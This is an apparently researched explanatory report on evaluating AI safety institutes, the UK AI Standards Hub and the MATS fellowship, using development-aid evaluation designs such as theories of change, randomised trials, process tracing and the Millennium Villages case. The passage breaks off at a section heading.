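# How to evaluate whether AI safety institutes and field-building programmes work

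## What are AI safety institutes and field-building programmes meant to achieve?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises ministers and officials on them. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and within a year there were about ten. A field-building programme is a course, fellowship or mentoring scheme meant to bring people into AI safety work or speed their entry. Governments also support standards hubs, which help firms, regulators and researchers write, find and use technical standards. These are published specifications that an industry has agreed for building or checking something.

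Taxpayers and private funders pay for AI safety institutes and field-building programmes in the hope of preventing harm, and they want to know whether the money does any good. These bodies publish many figures, such as the number of models tested, events held and fellows trained, but the figures mostly describe effort. Writing out, step by step, how a few real bodies are supposed to make a difference helps show how far these figures are from measuring whether they do.

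### Three bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading AI models before and after release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and try to bypass developers' safeguards. AISI says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. AI companies also use its findings, and outside researchers use its grants and free testing software. AISI does not license models. In *Our First Year*, published on its first anniversary, Ilott and Leung, two of its leaders, stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Most of its counterparts do not license models either, and a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, concludes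 that they guide regulation but do not make it.

The AI Standards Hub is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. It opened in October 2022 with government support. It keeps an online database of AI standards, holds events, prepares teaching materials and publishes research, for instance on gaps in existing standards. It serves firms choosing which standards to follow and experts who might help write new ones. Accounts of its aim differ slightly, and the hub could achieve one version without the other. The UK government's press release for the pilot, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as increasing the British contribution to global standards. *AI Standards Hub recently launched by Turing*, a notice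 from the Bayes Centre, a partner of the Turing Institute, describes it as improving how AI is used across the economy.

MATS is a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that runs research fellowships. Its stated purpose is to solve a "talent pipeline bottleneck", so the intended beneficiaries include the laboratories and institutes that will later hire the fellows. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks. Fellows worked under mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent research groups, on topics that include alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), security and governance. MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows who do well can apply to continue for another six to twelve months.

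### From money to results

Evaluators in development aid have long described programmes as a results chain, a sequence of causes and effects from resources to goal. The OECD, whose aid committee coordinates donors, gives the standard definitions in its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). Inputs are the money, people, materials and institutions that a programme uses, and activities are the work done with them. Outputs are the products and services that result, outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the ultimate or longer-term changes.

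People apply these words loosely. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for civil society organisations, warns that agencies do not use them consistently. The OECD, for example, counts new skills among a programme's outputs, where many evaluators would call them outcomes. A simple test is to ask who acts. An output is what the body itself produces, an outcome is what other people then do differently, and the impact is the change in the world that was the aim. The OECD's own note points the same way, since it describes outputs as lying within the control of the team that runs the programme. For the three bodies the chains look roughly like this:

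| Step | AISI | AI Standards Hub | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff, computing power, early access to models | Government support, staff and expertise of the three partners | Funders' money, mentors' time, computing, offices |
| Activities | Testing models, attacking their safeguards, research | Tracking standards, running events, analysing gaps | Selecting fellows, mentoring them |
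| Outputs | A weakness reported to a developer, a briefing for ministers | A database, a course, a gap analysis | Trained fellows, research papers |
| Outcomes | The developer fixes the weakness, officials prepare or act | A firm adopts a standard and checks its AI differently, British experts join the committees that write standards | Fellows take up safety work, or do so sooner; some found organisations |
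| Impact | Less misuse of AI and fewer serious accidents | AI systems in everyday use fail less often | Safer AI, through research that developers apply |

A table of this kind doesn't explain why one row should lead to the next. The glossary in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* notes the same fault in many "logic models", which list a programme's activities and results without explaining how they connect. A theory of change gives that explanation by setting out the steps from activities to impact and the assumptions behind each step.

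AISI has two such theories, because it works through companies and through government. On the company route, its testers receive a model before release, find a way round the safeguards and report it. The developer closes the gap, and a criminal who later tries the same trick fails. This requires the developer to hand over the model, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill. (The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, can request information and impose penalties.) The testers must then find weaknesses that matter to real attackers and that the company's own staff would have missed, and the company must act on the report. Finally, the attacker must be unable to switch to another model, which looks doubtful for cyberattacks. When AISI compared models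 whose weights anyone can download with the leading closed ones, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A better safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay a patient attacker by only months.

On the government route, test results give officials a basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene", in Ilott and Leung's words. At the end of November 2026, AISI's directors published an example of advice to government, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The letter is an output. If the Prime Minister changes a policy because of it, that is an outcome, and whether the new policy prevents any harm is a separate question. This route assumes that officials understand the findings and act on them, and that results from controlled tests carry over to the real world. On the second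 assumption, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced AISI's first report on trends in AI capabilities, cautions that the findings are not an assessment of real-world risk today.

The Hub's theory of change assumes that firms ignore standards because they do not know about them. With the database, an engineer can find a suitable standard, follow it when testing a product, and catch faults that would otherwise have reached customers. This could work well if the assumption is right, but a better database will change little if firms ignore standards because compliance is expensive. The standards must also be good, which the Hub can influence only indirectly, through the people it draws into the committees.

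The crucial assumption behind MATS is that AI safety lacks capable people more than it lacks money, jobs or good ideas. For the programme to work, the fellowship must also teach fellows something, or at least give employers a reliable sign of their ability. Fellows must then take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less able. Finally, their research must reach the people who build AI systems and change what they do, which a ten-week fellowship can influence only indirectly.

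### What would have happened anyway

Most of these assumptions are claims about cause, and evaluators have four terms for the reasoning involved.

The **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the programme. If a person's headache goes away an hour after they take a pill, the counterfactual is how their head would have felt by then without the pill.

**Attribution** means working out how much of a result a programme caused. A gardener who tosses a coin for each tomato plant to decide whether to feed it can attribute the difference in yield between the fed and unfed plants to the feed.

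A programme **contributes** to a result if it is one of several causes that together produced it. Its share of the result may be impossible to measure, just as nobody could say what percentage of a loaf is due to the yeast.

**Selection bias** is the error that comes from comparing people or places that differed before the programme. For example, gym members are fitter than their neighbours partly because fit people are more likely to join.

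The counterfactual can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a fellowship takes 100 people and that 70 of them work in AI safety two years later. If 50 would have done so without it, the fellowship brought 20 people into the field. It may still have helped the other 50, because the OECD counts a result as additional if it comes sooner or at higher quality, as well as when it would not have come at all. If those 50 each started six months earlier, the programme added 25 years of work on top of the 20 new careers. For a real programme, only the number of participants and the number who later work in the field are easy to find out.

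Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS and now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and MATS quotes this in its call for applicants. This is real evidence, because Hobbhahn knows better than anyone how Apollo began. But it is one founder's judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody could observe, and a call for applicants is unlikely to quote a founder who would have managed without help.

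### Where the chains are hard to check

**The harm is rare.** AISI exists largely to prevent events that have seldom or never happened, such as a biological attack planned with the help of an AI system. This makes the last link of its chain, from the fix to the fall in misuse, hard to observe. If a year passes without an attack, perhaps the fix stopped one, or perhaps nobody was going to try. Earlier links are much easier to observe. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, mentions dozens of weaknesses found in tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a tester can check whether a particular gap has closed. MATS aims to prevent much the same rare disasters, so the last link of its chain has the same problem. The Hub has less of this problem because ordinary AI products go wrong often enough for someone to count the failures.

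Results can take years to appear, which matters most for judging whether MATS fellows' careers make AI safer. A fellow from 2026 may do their most useful work in the 2030s, or leave the field before then. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, believes there is only a "narrow window" in which to prepare for transformative AI. If he is right, an evaluation that waits for careers to mature could come too late to be useful. For the Hub, the delay comes earlier, between outputs and outcomes, because committees take years to agree on a standard and firms take more years to adopt it. AISI's company route is comparatively quick. Its government route may be slow, because the value of a crisis exercise held with security officials in 2025 will become clear only if a crisis comes.

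**Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.** This is true of every causal claim, and it affects the link from outputs to outcomes in all three chains. We can't observe whether the developer would have found and fixed the weakness without AISI, whether the firm would have adopted the standard without the Hub, perhaps because a customer insisted on it, or whether the fellow would have entered the field without MATS. The problem is more serious for AISI and the Hub, because there is no second Britain without them to use as a comparison. MATS has hundreds of fellows and many unsuccessful applicants, so in principle its fellows can be compared with similar people who didn't take part. In practice, selection bias makes this difficult, because MATS chooses fellows for their promise and the applicants it rejects were, on average, less likely to succeed to begin with.

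### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a programme works may have any of three questions in mind.

An institute's or programme's own records usually show whether it delivered its activities and outputs. Beaumont reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and an auditor could check that number without any theory of cause and effect.

Outcomes are changes in what others do that would not have happened without the institute or programme. Thirty tests might have led to important fixes or to none, and thousands of people might visit a database without any of their firms changing how they work.

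Whether the change was worth the money depends on what else the same funds could have achieved. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British government set aside an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. Both are meant to reduce harm from AI, so proof that AISI does some good would not show that the £120 million was better spent there than on the lab.

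The answers can differ sharply for the same programme. At MATS's published rates, living allowance and computing come to about $30,000 a fellow for ten weeks, before housing, staff and other costs. In the invented example above, these two items would cost $3 million for 100 fellows. That is about $43,000 for each of the 70 who later work in AI safety, but $150,000 for each of the 20 who would not otherwise have entered the field. Whether $150,000 is a good price depends on what a funder would have to pay to bring in a comparable researcher some other way.

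## Which evaluation designs has development aid used, and when does each fit?

Evaluators of development aid faced slow and hard-to-see results long before any government opened an AI safety institute. Donors fund goals such as better schools and more honest government in countries that most of their taxpayers never visit, where trade, politics and harvests also change people's lives. Parliaments have pressed for proof that the money helps, and aid agencies have responded by publishing many evaluations and arguing openly about methods. This makes aid the best-documented source of evaluation designs. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the evaluation guidance for all of central government, takes its diagram of what influences an outcome from a study of aid.

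The OECD's aid committee asks evaluators to judge a programme against six criteria: relevance (does it meet a real need?), coherence (does it fit with what others are doing?), effectiveness (does it achieve its objectives?), efficiency (does it use its resources well?), impact (what difference does it make?) and sustainability (will the benefits last?). Impact is the hardest to judge, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the programme. Most of the debate in aid evaluation has been about which design to use for this. A design is the reasoning that leads from data to a conclusion about cause. It is distinct from methods such as interviews and surveys, and the same survey can be used in several designs.

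### Randomised trials and their critics

A randomised trial assigns people at random to get the programme or go without it. If the two groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as ambition. This removes selection bias, so a later difference between the groups is the effect of the programme, apart from some chance variation.

Researchers brought randomised trials to public policy from medicine, where they were the accepted way to test drugs. Advocates thought that politicians followed ideology and lobbyists partly because they couldn't tell good evidence from bad. In a well-known aid example, the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer (2004) compared Kenyan schoolchildren who received deworming treatment with others who did not. Trials soon became the standard against which agencies judged other designs. *Broadening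 the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (Stern, Stame and colleagues, 2012) reviewed a range of agencies' guidance to evaluators and found that most of it described experiments as the "gold standard".

DFID, then the UK's aid department, commissioned Stern and colleagues' study after finding that experimental and statistical designs suited only a small part of its work. In its brief, DFID repeated a suggestion that 5% of donors' programmes are suitable for randomised trials. It gave no source for the figure and acknowledged that it might be too low, so the figure is best read as an impression. The reasons trials suit few programmes are easier to check. According to Stern and colleagues, a trial works best if there is one main cause and one main effect, if evaluators can stop the programme from reaching the control group, and if there are enough people or places for statistical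 analysis. Cash payments to poor families can meet these conditions, although agencies had to pay them under uniform rules to make a trial possible. A fund in Malawi that supported varied civil society projects, in the hope of "increasingly accountable, inclusive and responsive governance", met hardly any of the conditions.

Critics also point out that a trial only shows whether a programme worked in one place at one time. Repeating it in many settings would help but is often too expensive. The limitation is serious for AI safety training, because the jobs that fellows compete for may have changed by the time the results are available.

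Some other objections are weaker. In *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations*, written for 3ie, which funds evaluations of aid, White and Phillips (2012) reject the claim that complicated programmes rule out large statistical comparisons. Rural electrification may affect schooling, income and family size in many ways, but knowing its total effect is still useful. Ethical objections to leaving people without help don't always rule out a comparison either, since evaluators can compare a new programme with the usual service.

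Evaluators can also use an "encouragement" design, in which everyone may join but chance decides who gets an extra push. Suppose a national health insurance scheme is open to all, and evaluators send someone to help 1,000 randomly chosen households enrol while leaving another 1,000 alone. Of the visited households, 60% enrol, against 40% of the others. Later, 20% of the visited households have to borrow money for medical treatment, against 24% of the others. The visits therefore raised enrolment by 20 percentage points and cut borrowing by 4. Dividing 4 by 20 suggests that, among households that enrolled because of a visit, insurance kept one in five from having to borrow. This holds only if the visits did not affect borrowing in any other way. The method also needs large samples, because most households would have made the same choice with or without a visit. Even with 2,000 households,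 a gap of 4 points is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

### Fitting the design to the question and the programme

Stern and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose a design by matching the evaluation question and the programme's attributes, including the data it can supply, to the available designs. They found that evaluators often neglected to do this. In ten evaluations that used methods beyond trials and statistics, the questions were sometimes too broad, too narrow or missing, and some of the methods could not have answered them.

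The right evaluation design depends on which of four questions about impact is being asked. Finding out how much of a result a programme caused takes a trial or a statistical comparison. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the programme made a difference, as one cause among several, can also compare a handful of cases or test each step in the theory of change. Explaining how it made a difference requires a close study of people's reasons and circumstances, and predicting whether it will work elsewhere requires evidence from several settings. A minister deciding whether to keep AISI open might be satisfied to learn that it made a difference, but a funder who wants to know whether $150,000 is a fair price for an extra AI safety researcher needs to know how many researchers the programme added.

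To find out which attributes matter, Stern and colleagues examined six programmes that DFID regarded as hard to evaluate, including one against violence towards women in Bihar, India, and the response to the 2010 Haiti earthquake. All six worked through intermediaries, varied their activities from place to place and overlapped with other programmes that had similar aims. In five, the intended effects were long-term and hard to measure. AISI shares most of these attributes, since it also works through others, and AI companies run their own safety tests alongside it.

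When evaluators study only one piece of a programme like this, the narrower the piece, the less they learn about the whole. They could establish fairly firmly, for instance, whether a developer closed a particular gap after AISI reported it. But AISI's fixes could each succeed without reducing misuse, if criminals switch models. Aid researchers call one form of this problem the "micro-macro paradox", in which most individual projects succeed but the larger programmes they belong to often fail.

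The case for matching designs to programmes is stronger than the evidence that alternatives to trials work well in practice. Stern and colleagues relied mostly on desk research and described their work as a "proof of concept". They found few examples of good practice outside experimental and quantitative work. Evaluators had often analysed their interviews poorly, and some had given successes more attention than failures.

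### Four ways of reasoning about causes

Each design rests on an idea of what counts as evidence for a cause, and Stern and colleagues group these ideas into four families.

The oldest design relies on regularity, the idea that if a cause and an effect keep appearing together across many varied cases, there is some reason to connect them. Economists have used it to study whether aid makes countries grow, by comparing aid and growth across many countries. One difficulty is that donors may send more aid to countries in trouble, in which case aid and slow growth will go together even if aid does no harm. Howard White, who studied the question in the 1990s, rejected such comparisons and preferred case studies of individual countries, for which he estimated what the national and government accounts would have looked like without aid.

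Counterfactual reasoning compares two situations that are alike except for the programme. For example, a trial of cash payments compares families who receive them with similar families who don't, and the difference in their children's school attendance is the effect. This kind of comparison is good at removing bias, but it doesn't explain the result. If families receive the money only if their children go to school, a simple trial can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the attendance requirement.

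Other results depend on **multiple causation**, where several causes have to combine. Stern and colleagues give the example of a maternal health programme that trains midwives, improves newborn care, teaches families about health and targets people on low incomes. Midwives may achieve little without the rest of the package. An ingredient is a "contributory cause" if the package was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that ingredient, even though another package might also have worked. Evaluators can look for such packages with qualitative comparative analysis, recording which ingredients each of several districts had and finding the combinations that go with success. According to the UK government, the method works best with 10 to 50 cases. It isn't practical with very many ingredients, since eight of them, each present or absent, already make 256 possible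 combinations.

Evaluators who use generative reasoning look for the mechanism that produces an effect. For example, keeping children in school after the age of eleven helps them because teachers teach them, so it will do little good in a village with no trained teacher or no classroom. An evaluator can study a mechanism in a single case. White and Phillips describe a study of whether a set of management practices improved an urban hospital in Ho, Ghana. The researchers started with a theory of how such practices affect performance, then wrote out how leadership style and the hospital's working climate might produce different results there. A study of this kind can explain a great deal but gives little idea of the size of an effect, and evaluators who work closely with staff may lose their independence.

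### Counting the units

The choice among these designs depends partly on how many units there are. White and Phillips distinguish large-n from small-n evaluation by the number of units to which a programme is assigned and for which there are data. A unit may be a person, a school, a district or a whole country. An evaluation is large-n if it has enough units for a statistical test of the difference between those with the programme and those without it, and small-n if it has too few.

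The number of people who benefit can be a misleading guide to sample size. A change in a country's import tariffs affects millions of people, but n is one. Evaluators of a nutrition project in Bangladesh had data from six sub-districts, but the project advised couples, instead of women alone, in only one of them. The evaluators couldn't tell whether any difference was due to advising couples or to something else about that sub-district, no matter how many couples took part.

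MATS decides on each applicant separately, so an evaluation of its fellowship can be large-n. An evaluation of AISI has an n of one, however many testers AISI hires or models it examines. Institutes in other countries don't make a clean comparison because they differ from AISI in powers, budget and purpose. Countries without an institute don't either, because the leading AI models are used worldwide. When AISI leads a developer to fix a weakness, it is fixed for everyone.

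Evaluators can still use both kinds of evaluation within a single body. For example, each application for an AISI research grant is a separate unit. The AI Standards Hub is one organisation, but its intended users include many firms, so evaluators could use an encouragement design by inviting some of them at random to a workshop.

Small-n evaluations can be quantitative, and economists often use mathematical models of the economy to study a single national policy. White and Phillips concentrate on approaches that rely mainly on interviews and documents, because evaluators agree least about how to do these well. In several of these approaches, including process tracing and contribution analysis, the evaluator sets out the theory of change, lists rival explanations for the result and gathers evidence that could confirm or rule out each one. White and Phillips think that this can establish a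 cause beyond reasonable doubt. They also warn that interviewees may misjudge why something happened and that evaluators may select evidence that suits their conclusions, so collecting and analysing the evidence needs as much care as the logic.

### What the British government advises

The UK government revised the Magenta Book in May 2026, for the first time since 2020, and added annexes on testing policies in small steps and on transparency in research. It advises officials to begin with the theory of change and agree on a short list of questions before looking for a design. Comparisons are more feasible when a programme stays the same while it runs, has identifiable participants and produces a large effect soon. They are harder when it starts everywhere at once.

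Some of these conditions depend on decisions managers make before launch, such as whether to introduce a programme in stages, allocate places at random or admit people by score. If random allocation is impossible, evaluators may still be able to find a comparison. Matching pairs participants with similar people who did not take part. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff. An interrupted time series tests whether an existing trend changes when the programme begins. All of these designs need data, so a fellowship that discards its applicants' scores cannot later use regression discontinuity.

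A comparison also needs enough people. If a fellowship raised the share of participants who go on to work in AI safety from 50% to 60%, a study of 100 fellows and 100 comparable applicants would detect the gain only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, evaluators might wrongly conclude that the fellowship had no effect.

If no comparison is possible, the government recommends theory-based methods, such as process tracing, contribution analysis and qualitative comparative analysis. Evaluators can use these to judge whether and why a programme contributed to a change, but not to estimate the size of its contribution precisely. The flowchart for choosing a comparison method lists them as the option to consider when no other seems suitable. DFID had asked Stern and colleagues to test a bolder claim, that the alternatives to trials are "different but equal". The disagreement makes no practical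 difference to the evaluation of AISI, which has nothing suitable to compare itself with. It matters more for a grants scheme, where an official who considers the two kinds of design equal might fail to use an available comparison.

Occasionally an evaluator can judge a programme's effect by observing what changes, without a comparison group. For example, a village gets a water supply and its people spend less time fetching water. This is safe only when nothing else would have caused the change, and it would be unwise to assume this when a developer with its own security team fixes a fault that AISI reported.

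Evaluation effort should be proportionate. The government considers light monitoring sufficient for a cheap, low-risk programme with good evidence behind it. A substantial evaluation is appropriate if a programme has a high profile, is very uncertain or risky, costs a lot, or could produce many lessons useful elsewhere. For a pilot, officials should consider the cost of the full programme that might follow. AISI, a new and costly kind of institution, seems to meet all four criteria. A small training course may meet only the last, but the government considers that reason enough.

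For the bodies that concern AI safety, these considerations lead to the following candidates.

| Body | Units | Candidate design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National safety institute | One | Process tracing or contribution analysis of particular decisions, such as a company's fix | Gives no reliable size for the effect; those involved may misjudge the institute's part in it |
| National safety institute | About ten worldwide | Qualitative comparison of institutes in different countries | Few and very different cases; benefits cross borders |
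| Standards hub | Many firms | Encouragement design, with random invitations to use the hub's services | Measures the effect only on firms that respond to an invitation; needs a large sample |
| Standards hub | One hub, followed over time | Interrupted time series of firms' use of standards | A new law or pressure from customers at the same time can look like the hub's effect |
| Training programme | Hundreds of applicants | Randomised trial among applicants of similar promise | Selectors give up some control; rejected applicants may join another programme |
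| Training programme | Applicants near the cutoff | Regression discontinuity | Reveals little about the strongest applicants; few people are close to the cutoff |
| Research grants | One per application | Lottery among proposals of similar quality | Unsuccessful teams may find money elsewhere; the value of research is hard to score |
| Research grants | One per application | Matching of funded and unfunded proposals | Reviewers may have seen differences in quality that the data miss |

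## What went wrong when aid agencies measured hard-to-measure goals?

As well as evaluations, aid agencies used routine figures to show that they were doing good. They reported to their governments how much money they had spent, how many children they had vaccinated and how many officials they had trained. Politicians wanted these figures to keep the agencies honest. Some people in aid came to think that reporting them was changing the work for the worse, most of all where the aim was something nobody could count, such as a competent health ministry.

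### Moving money to what can be counted

One of the fiercest complaints came from Natsios (2010), a former head of USAID, which was then the US government's main aid agency. *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* argued that the more "transformational" an aid programme is, the harder it is to measure. A transformational programme, in his sense, leaves a country able to run its own clinics, schools and courts after the donor has gone. For example, a charity with USAID money can vaccinate children itself and count them, but teaching a health ministry to do it takes years and depends on the ministry's leaders, and no one can tell whether it worked until the donor stops paying.

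Natsios blamed the "counter-bureaucracy", his name for the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that oversee other parts of government. USAID faced stiff penalties if it broke their rules, but none if its staff stopped talking to ministers about reform. A bad audit could end an officer's career. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, White House officials met monthly to discuss "burn rates", meaning how fast each programme was spending its money. This gave officers a reason to hire large American contractors instead of working through local institutions, which is slow. One senior USAID official estimated that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year. Programmes that had typically lasted ten years came to be planned one year at a time.

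Health programmes' share of the US foreign aid budget also rose, from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. In 2009 only 8% went to democracy and good governance, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. In the 1980s USAID gave 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships to officials and others from poor countries, and its officers considered these its most successful kind of programme. By 2010 it gave fewer than 1,000 a year, because scholarships could not produce the quick results that auditors wanted.

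Natsios's main example is PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS, which President Bush launched in 2003 with a request for $15 billion over five years. Its managers counted each person who walked into a clinic for antiretroviral drugs. Many never came back, so the count exaggerated the number under treatment. Contractors and charities ran much of the programme, and for the first five years it spent little on building national health systems, except in South Africa, where the government insisted on it. Natsios accepts that PEPFAR saved many lives, but he regards it as disaster relief, except that the patients need their drugs for life and their own countries may be unable to supply them if American money stops.

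The figures show that money moved towards health, but not that measurement was the reason. AIDS was killing huge numbers of people, and Natsios points out that nobody in donor countries lobbies in favour of disease, whereas farm lobbies oppose agricultural aid. He gives ease of measurement, together with political appeal, as the main reason for the shift, but he offers no test that would separate it from the other explanations. His argument is also somewhat circular, because if nobody can measure the results of transformational programmes, it is hard to know that they were transformational. For the scholarships, he relies on the opinions of USAID's officers and the agency's own evaluations. Even if he is right, a donor might reasonably prefer to save lives now.

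One of his best cases suggests that part of the problem is how long results take. In late 2001 he asked USAID's health staff when a new network of Afghan clinics would show results. They told him it would take at least six or seven years, so an auditor who wanted results within a year would have found none. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26%.

### When tight targets hurt

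Natsios argued mostly from experience. The political scientist Dan Honig looked for the same problem in data on thousands of projects, first in the book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) and then in the article *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019). "Navigation by judgment" means letting field staff decide what to do as they go, instead of steering them with targets from headquarters. The article analysed more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Agencies had rated each project's success, and Honig put the ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

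Honig also needed to measure how free each agency was. He used surveys that monitored the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement on how donors should behave. They recorded, for example, whether an agency's funding was predictable, whether it insisted on buying from its own country, and whether it used the recipient government's accounting and purchasing systems. He averaged these into a score from 0 to 1, on the theory that politicians who tightly control an agency cause it to tightly control its staff. USAID scored 0.36, ranking 30th of 33 agencies, and Britain's DFID scored 0.80, ranking second. The score measures freedom only indirectly, but it agreed fairly well with a small survey of aid experts (a correlation of 0.73).

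Honig compared each agency with itself, because one agency's 4 might be another's 3. He measured how much an agency's ratings fell between stable countries and fragile ones. For the least autonomous agency, his model predicts a drop of more than half a point between a country about as stable as Armenia and one about as fragile as Nigeria. For the most autonomous, the predicted drop is about 0.06 of a point. When conditions change quickly, the people on the spot know things that headquarters doesn't, and rigid targets stop them from using that knowledge.

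Honig thinks targets may well work better in predictable places, or for tasks best done by following a fixed procedure. Staff with more freedom can also make mistakes, play favourites or steal. *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of the book by the Australian development blog Devpolicy, says Honig also found a strong relationship between judgment and success where outsiders would struggle to verify a project's performance.

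In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID both tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID sent trainers and counted how many people attended their sessions, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". There is little evidence that the training helped, and some people delivering it thought it was failing. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set their own goals. Its project was not a great success, but Honig's interviewees saw some real changes in how the municipalities worked.

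Agencies produced the success ratings themselves or paid for them. An agency that exaggerated equally everywhere would not distort Honig's result, but one that exaggerated more in fragile countries would. The result held when he accounted for whether project staff, an independent unit or an outside contractor had done the rating. He could do less about having only nine agencies, which differ in many ways besides autonomy. Honig objects to managers using figures to steer staff while a project is running, but he needed 9,000 ratings of project results to make his case.

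### Looking like an institution

An organisation under pressure to show progress can also copy the appearance of a successful one. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this "isomorphic mimicry" in *Looking Like a State* (2012). A government adopts the laws, buildings and job titles of a better-run country, and donors reward it for doing so even though little changes for its people.

After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates visited infrequently, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Donors could photograph the buildings and report them as complete, but islanders still needed a judge to settle their disputes over land and inheritance.

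Evaluators can measure the gap between how an institution looks on paper and how it works in practice if they score both. Global Integrity, an organisation that assesses anti-corruption safeguards, rated Uganda's laws at 99.6 out of 100, the best it had ever seen. But Mallaney, writing about the case for the organisation, reports that Uganda's enforcement of those laws was below the global median.

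Pritchett and colleagues also warn of "premature load bearing", which means giving a young organisation more work than it can handle. When it fails, it loses the trust and political support it would have needed to improve. They accept that countries can borrow some things from each other, such as vaccines, which work anywhere. They see problems with borrowing in work such as teaching and judging, which depends on millions of decisions by people on the spot. The Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond Magic Bullets in Governance Reform* (2014) likewise concludes that donors' early attempts to transplant Western institutions largely failed.

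A new AI safety institute could fall into the same trap. Within a few months a government can appoint a director, publish a testing framework, sign agreements with AI companies and join an international network, and the institute would look much like AISI. But these steps would not show that companies hand over models early enough to test, or that anyone acts on the findings. Premature load bearing would mean asking twenty new employees to vouch for every leading model. They would rush the tests and miss something serious, and officials would stop listening to them.

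A new institute that is little used isn't necessarily a sham, because it has to be set up first, just as a court needs a building before it can hear cases. An evaluator should expect mostly formal structure in the first year and look for growing use after that.

### The Millennium Villages

Aid workers can also measure the right things and still draw the wrong conclusion. The Millennium Villages Project, championed by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, began in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004 and spread to more than a dozen sites in ten African countries. It gave poor villages a package that included fertiliser, mosquito nets, clinics, schools and roads. Its backers said that people in the poorest rural areas could lift themselves out of extreme poverty in five years.

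In June 2010 the project published its first results, for five sites. It compared each site with the same site three years earlier and called the changes "impacts". In Sauri, for instance, the share of households with a mobile phone had risen fourfold. But phones were spreading across Africa with or without the project. Clemens and Demombynes showed this using national surveys, as they recount in *The New Transparency in Development Economics* (2013). In the three countries with suitable surveys (Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria), they subtracted the change in rural areas of each village's region from the change in the village, a method economists call differences-in-differences. Averaged over all the indicators and sites, the estimated effect was about half what the project had claimed.

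The gains shrank substantially for 6 of 7 indicators in Kenya and 8 of 9 in Ghana, but only 4 of 9 in Nigeria. In Kenya, the share of births with a skilled attendant fell in the village while it rose in the region. But stunting among small children, a sign of chronic malnutrition, fell much more in the Kenyan and Nigerian villages than around them.

The project's estimated effect on maize yields depends heavily on the comparison used. According to figures that Clemens and Demombynes collected, yields in Sauri rose from 1.9 to 5.0 tons a hectare, so a before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 3.1 tons. Over roughly the same years, yields in the surrounding lowlands rose from about 0.6 to 1.25 tons. If Sauri's yields would have risen by the same 0.7 tons without the project, the project added 2.4 tons. But if they would have risen by the same percentage, they would have reached about 4.2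 tons anyway, and the project added only 0.8. The data can't show which assumption is right, because Sauri was already unusually productive at the start.

The project's staff objected that the comparison was misleading because the surrounding regions were receiving similar help from other sources. Clemens and Demombynes answered that this was the point of the comparison, because other people's projects are part of what would have happened without this one. They acknowledged that their estimates were rough, since the villages might have been developing differently from their regions before the project began.

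In a May 2012 paper in *The Lancet*, the project's researchers reported that deaths among young children were falling by 7.8% a year in the villages, three times as fast as the 2.6% in rural areas nationally. Critics, including Demombynes, found errors in both figures. The national figure covered an earlier and longer period, which hid how fast child deaths had been falling recently. Child mortality was in fact falling more slowly in the villages than nationwide. The researchers withdrew the comparison, and Sachs agreed that the villages should have been compared with national trends over the same years.

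*The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018), an evaluation co-authored by Sachs, compared the villages at the end of the ten-year project with similar ones elsewhere in each country. It found significant benefits on 30 of 40 outcomes, especially in farming and health, but no significant effect on poverty as measured by household consumption. The project met only a third of its targets. Nobody had planned a comparison group in 2005, so the evaluators had to choose one a decade later from villages the project had never surveyed. They matched villages using older regional surveys and maps, but they couldn't check directly that the two groups had started out alike.

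### In defence of measurement

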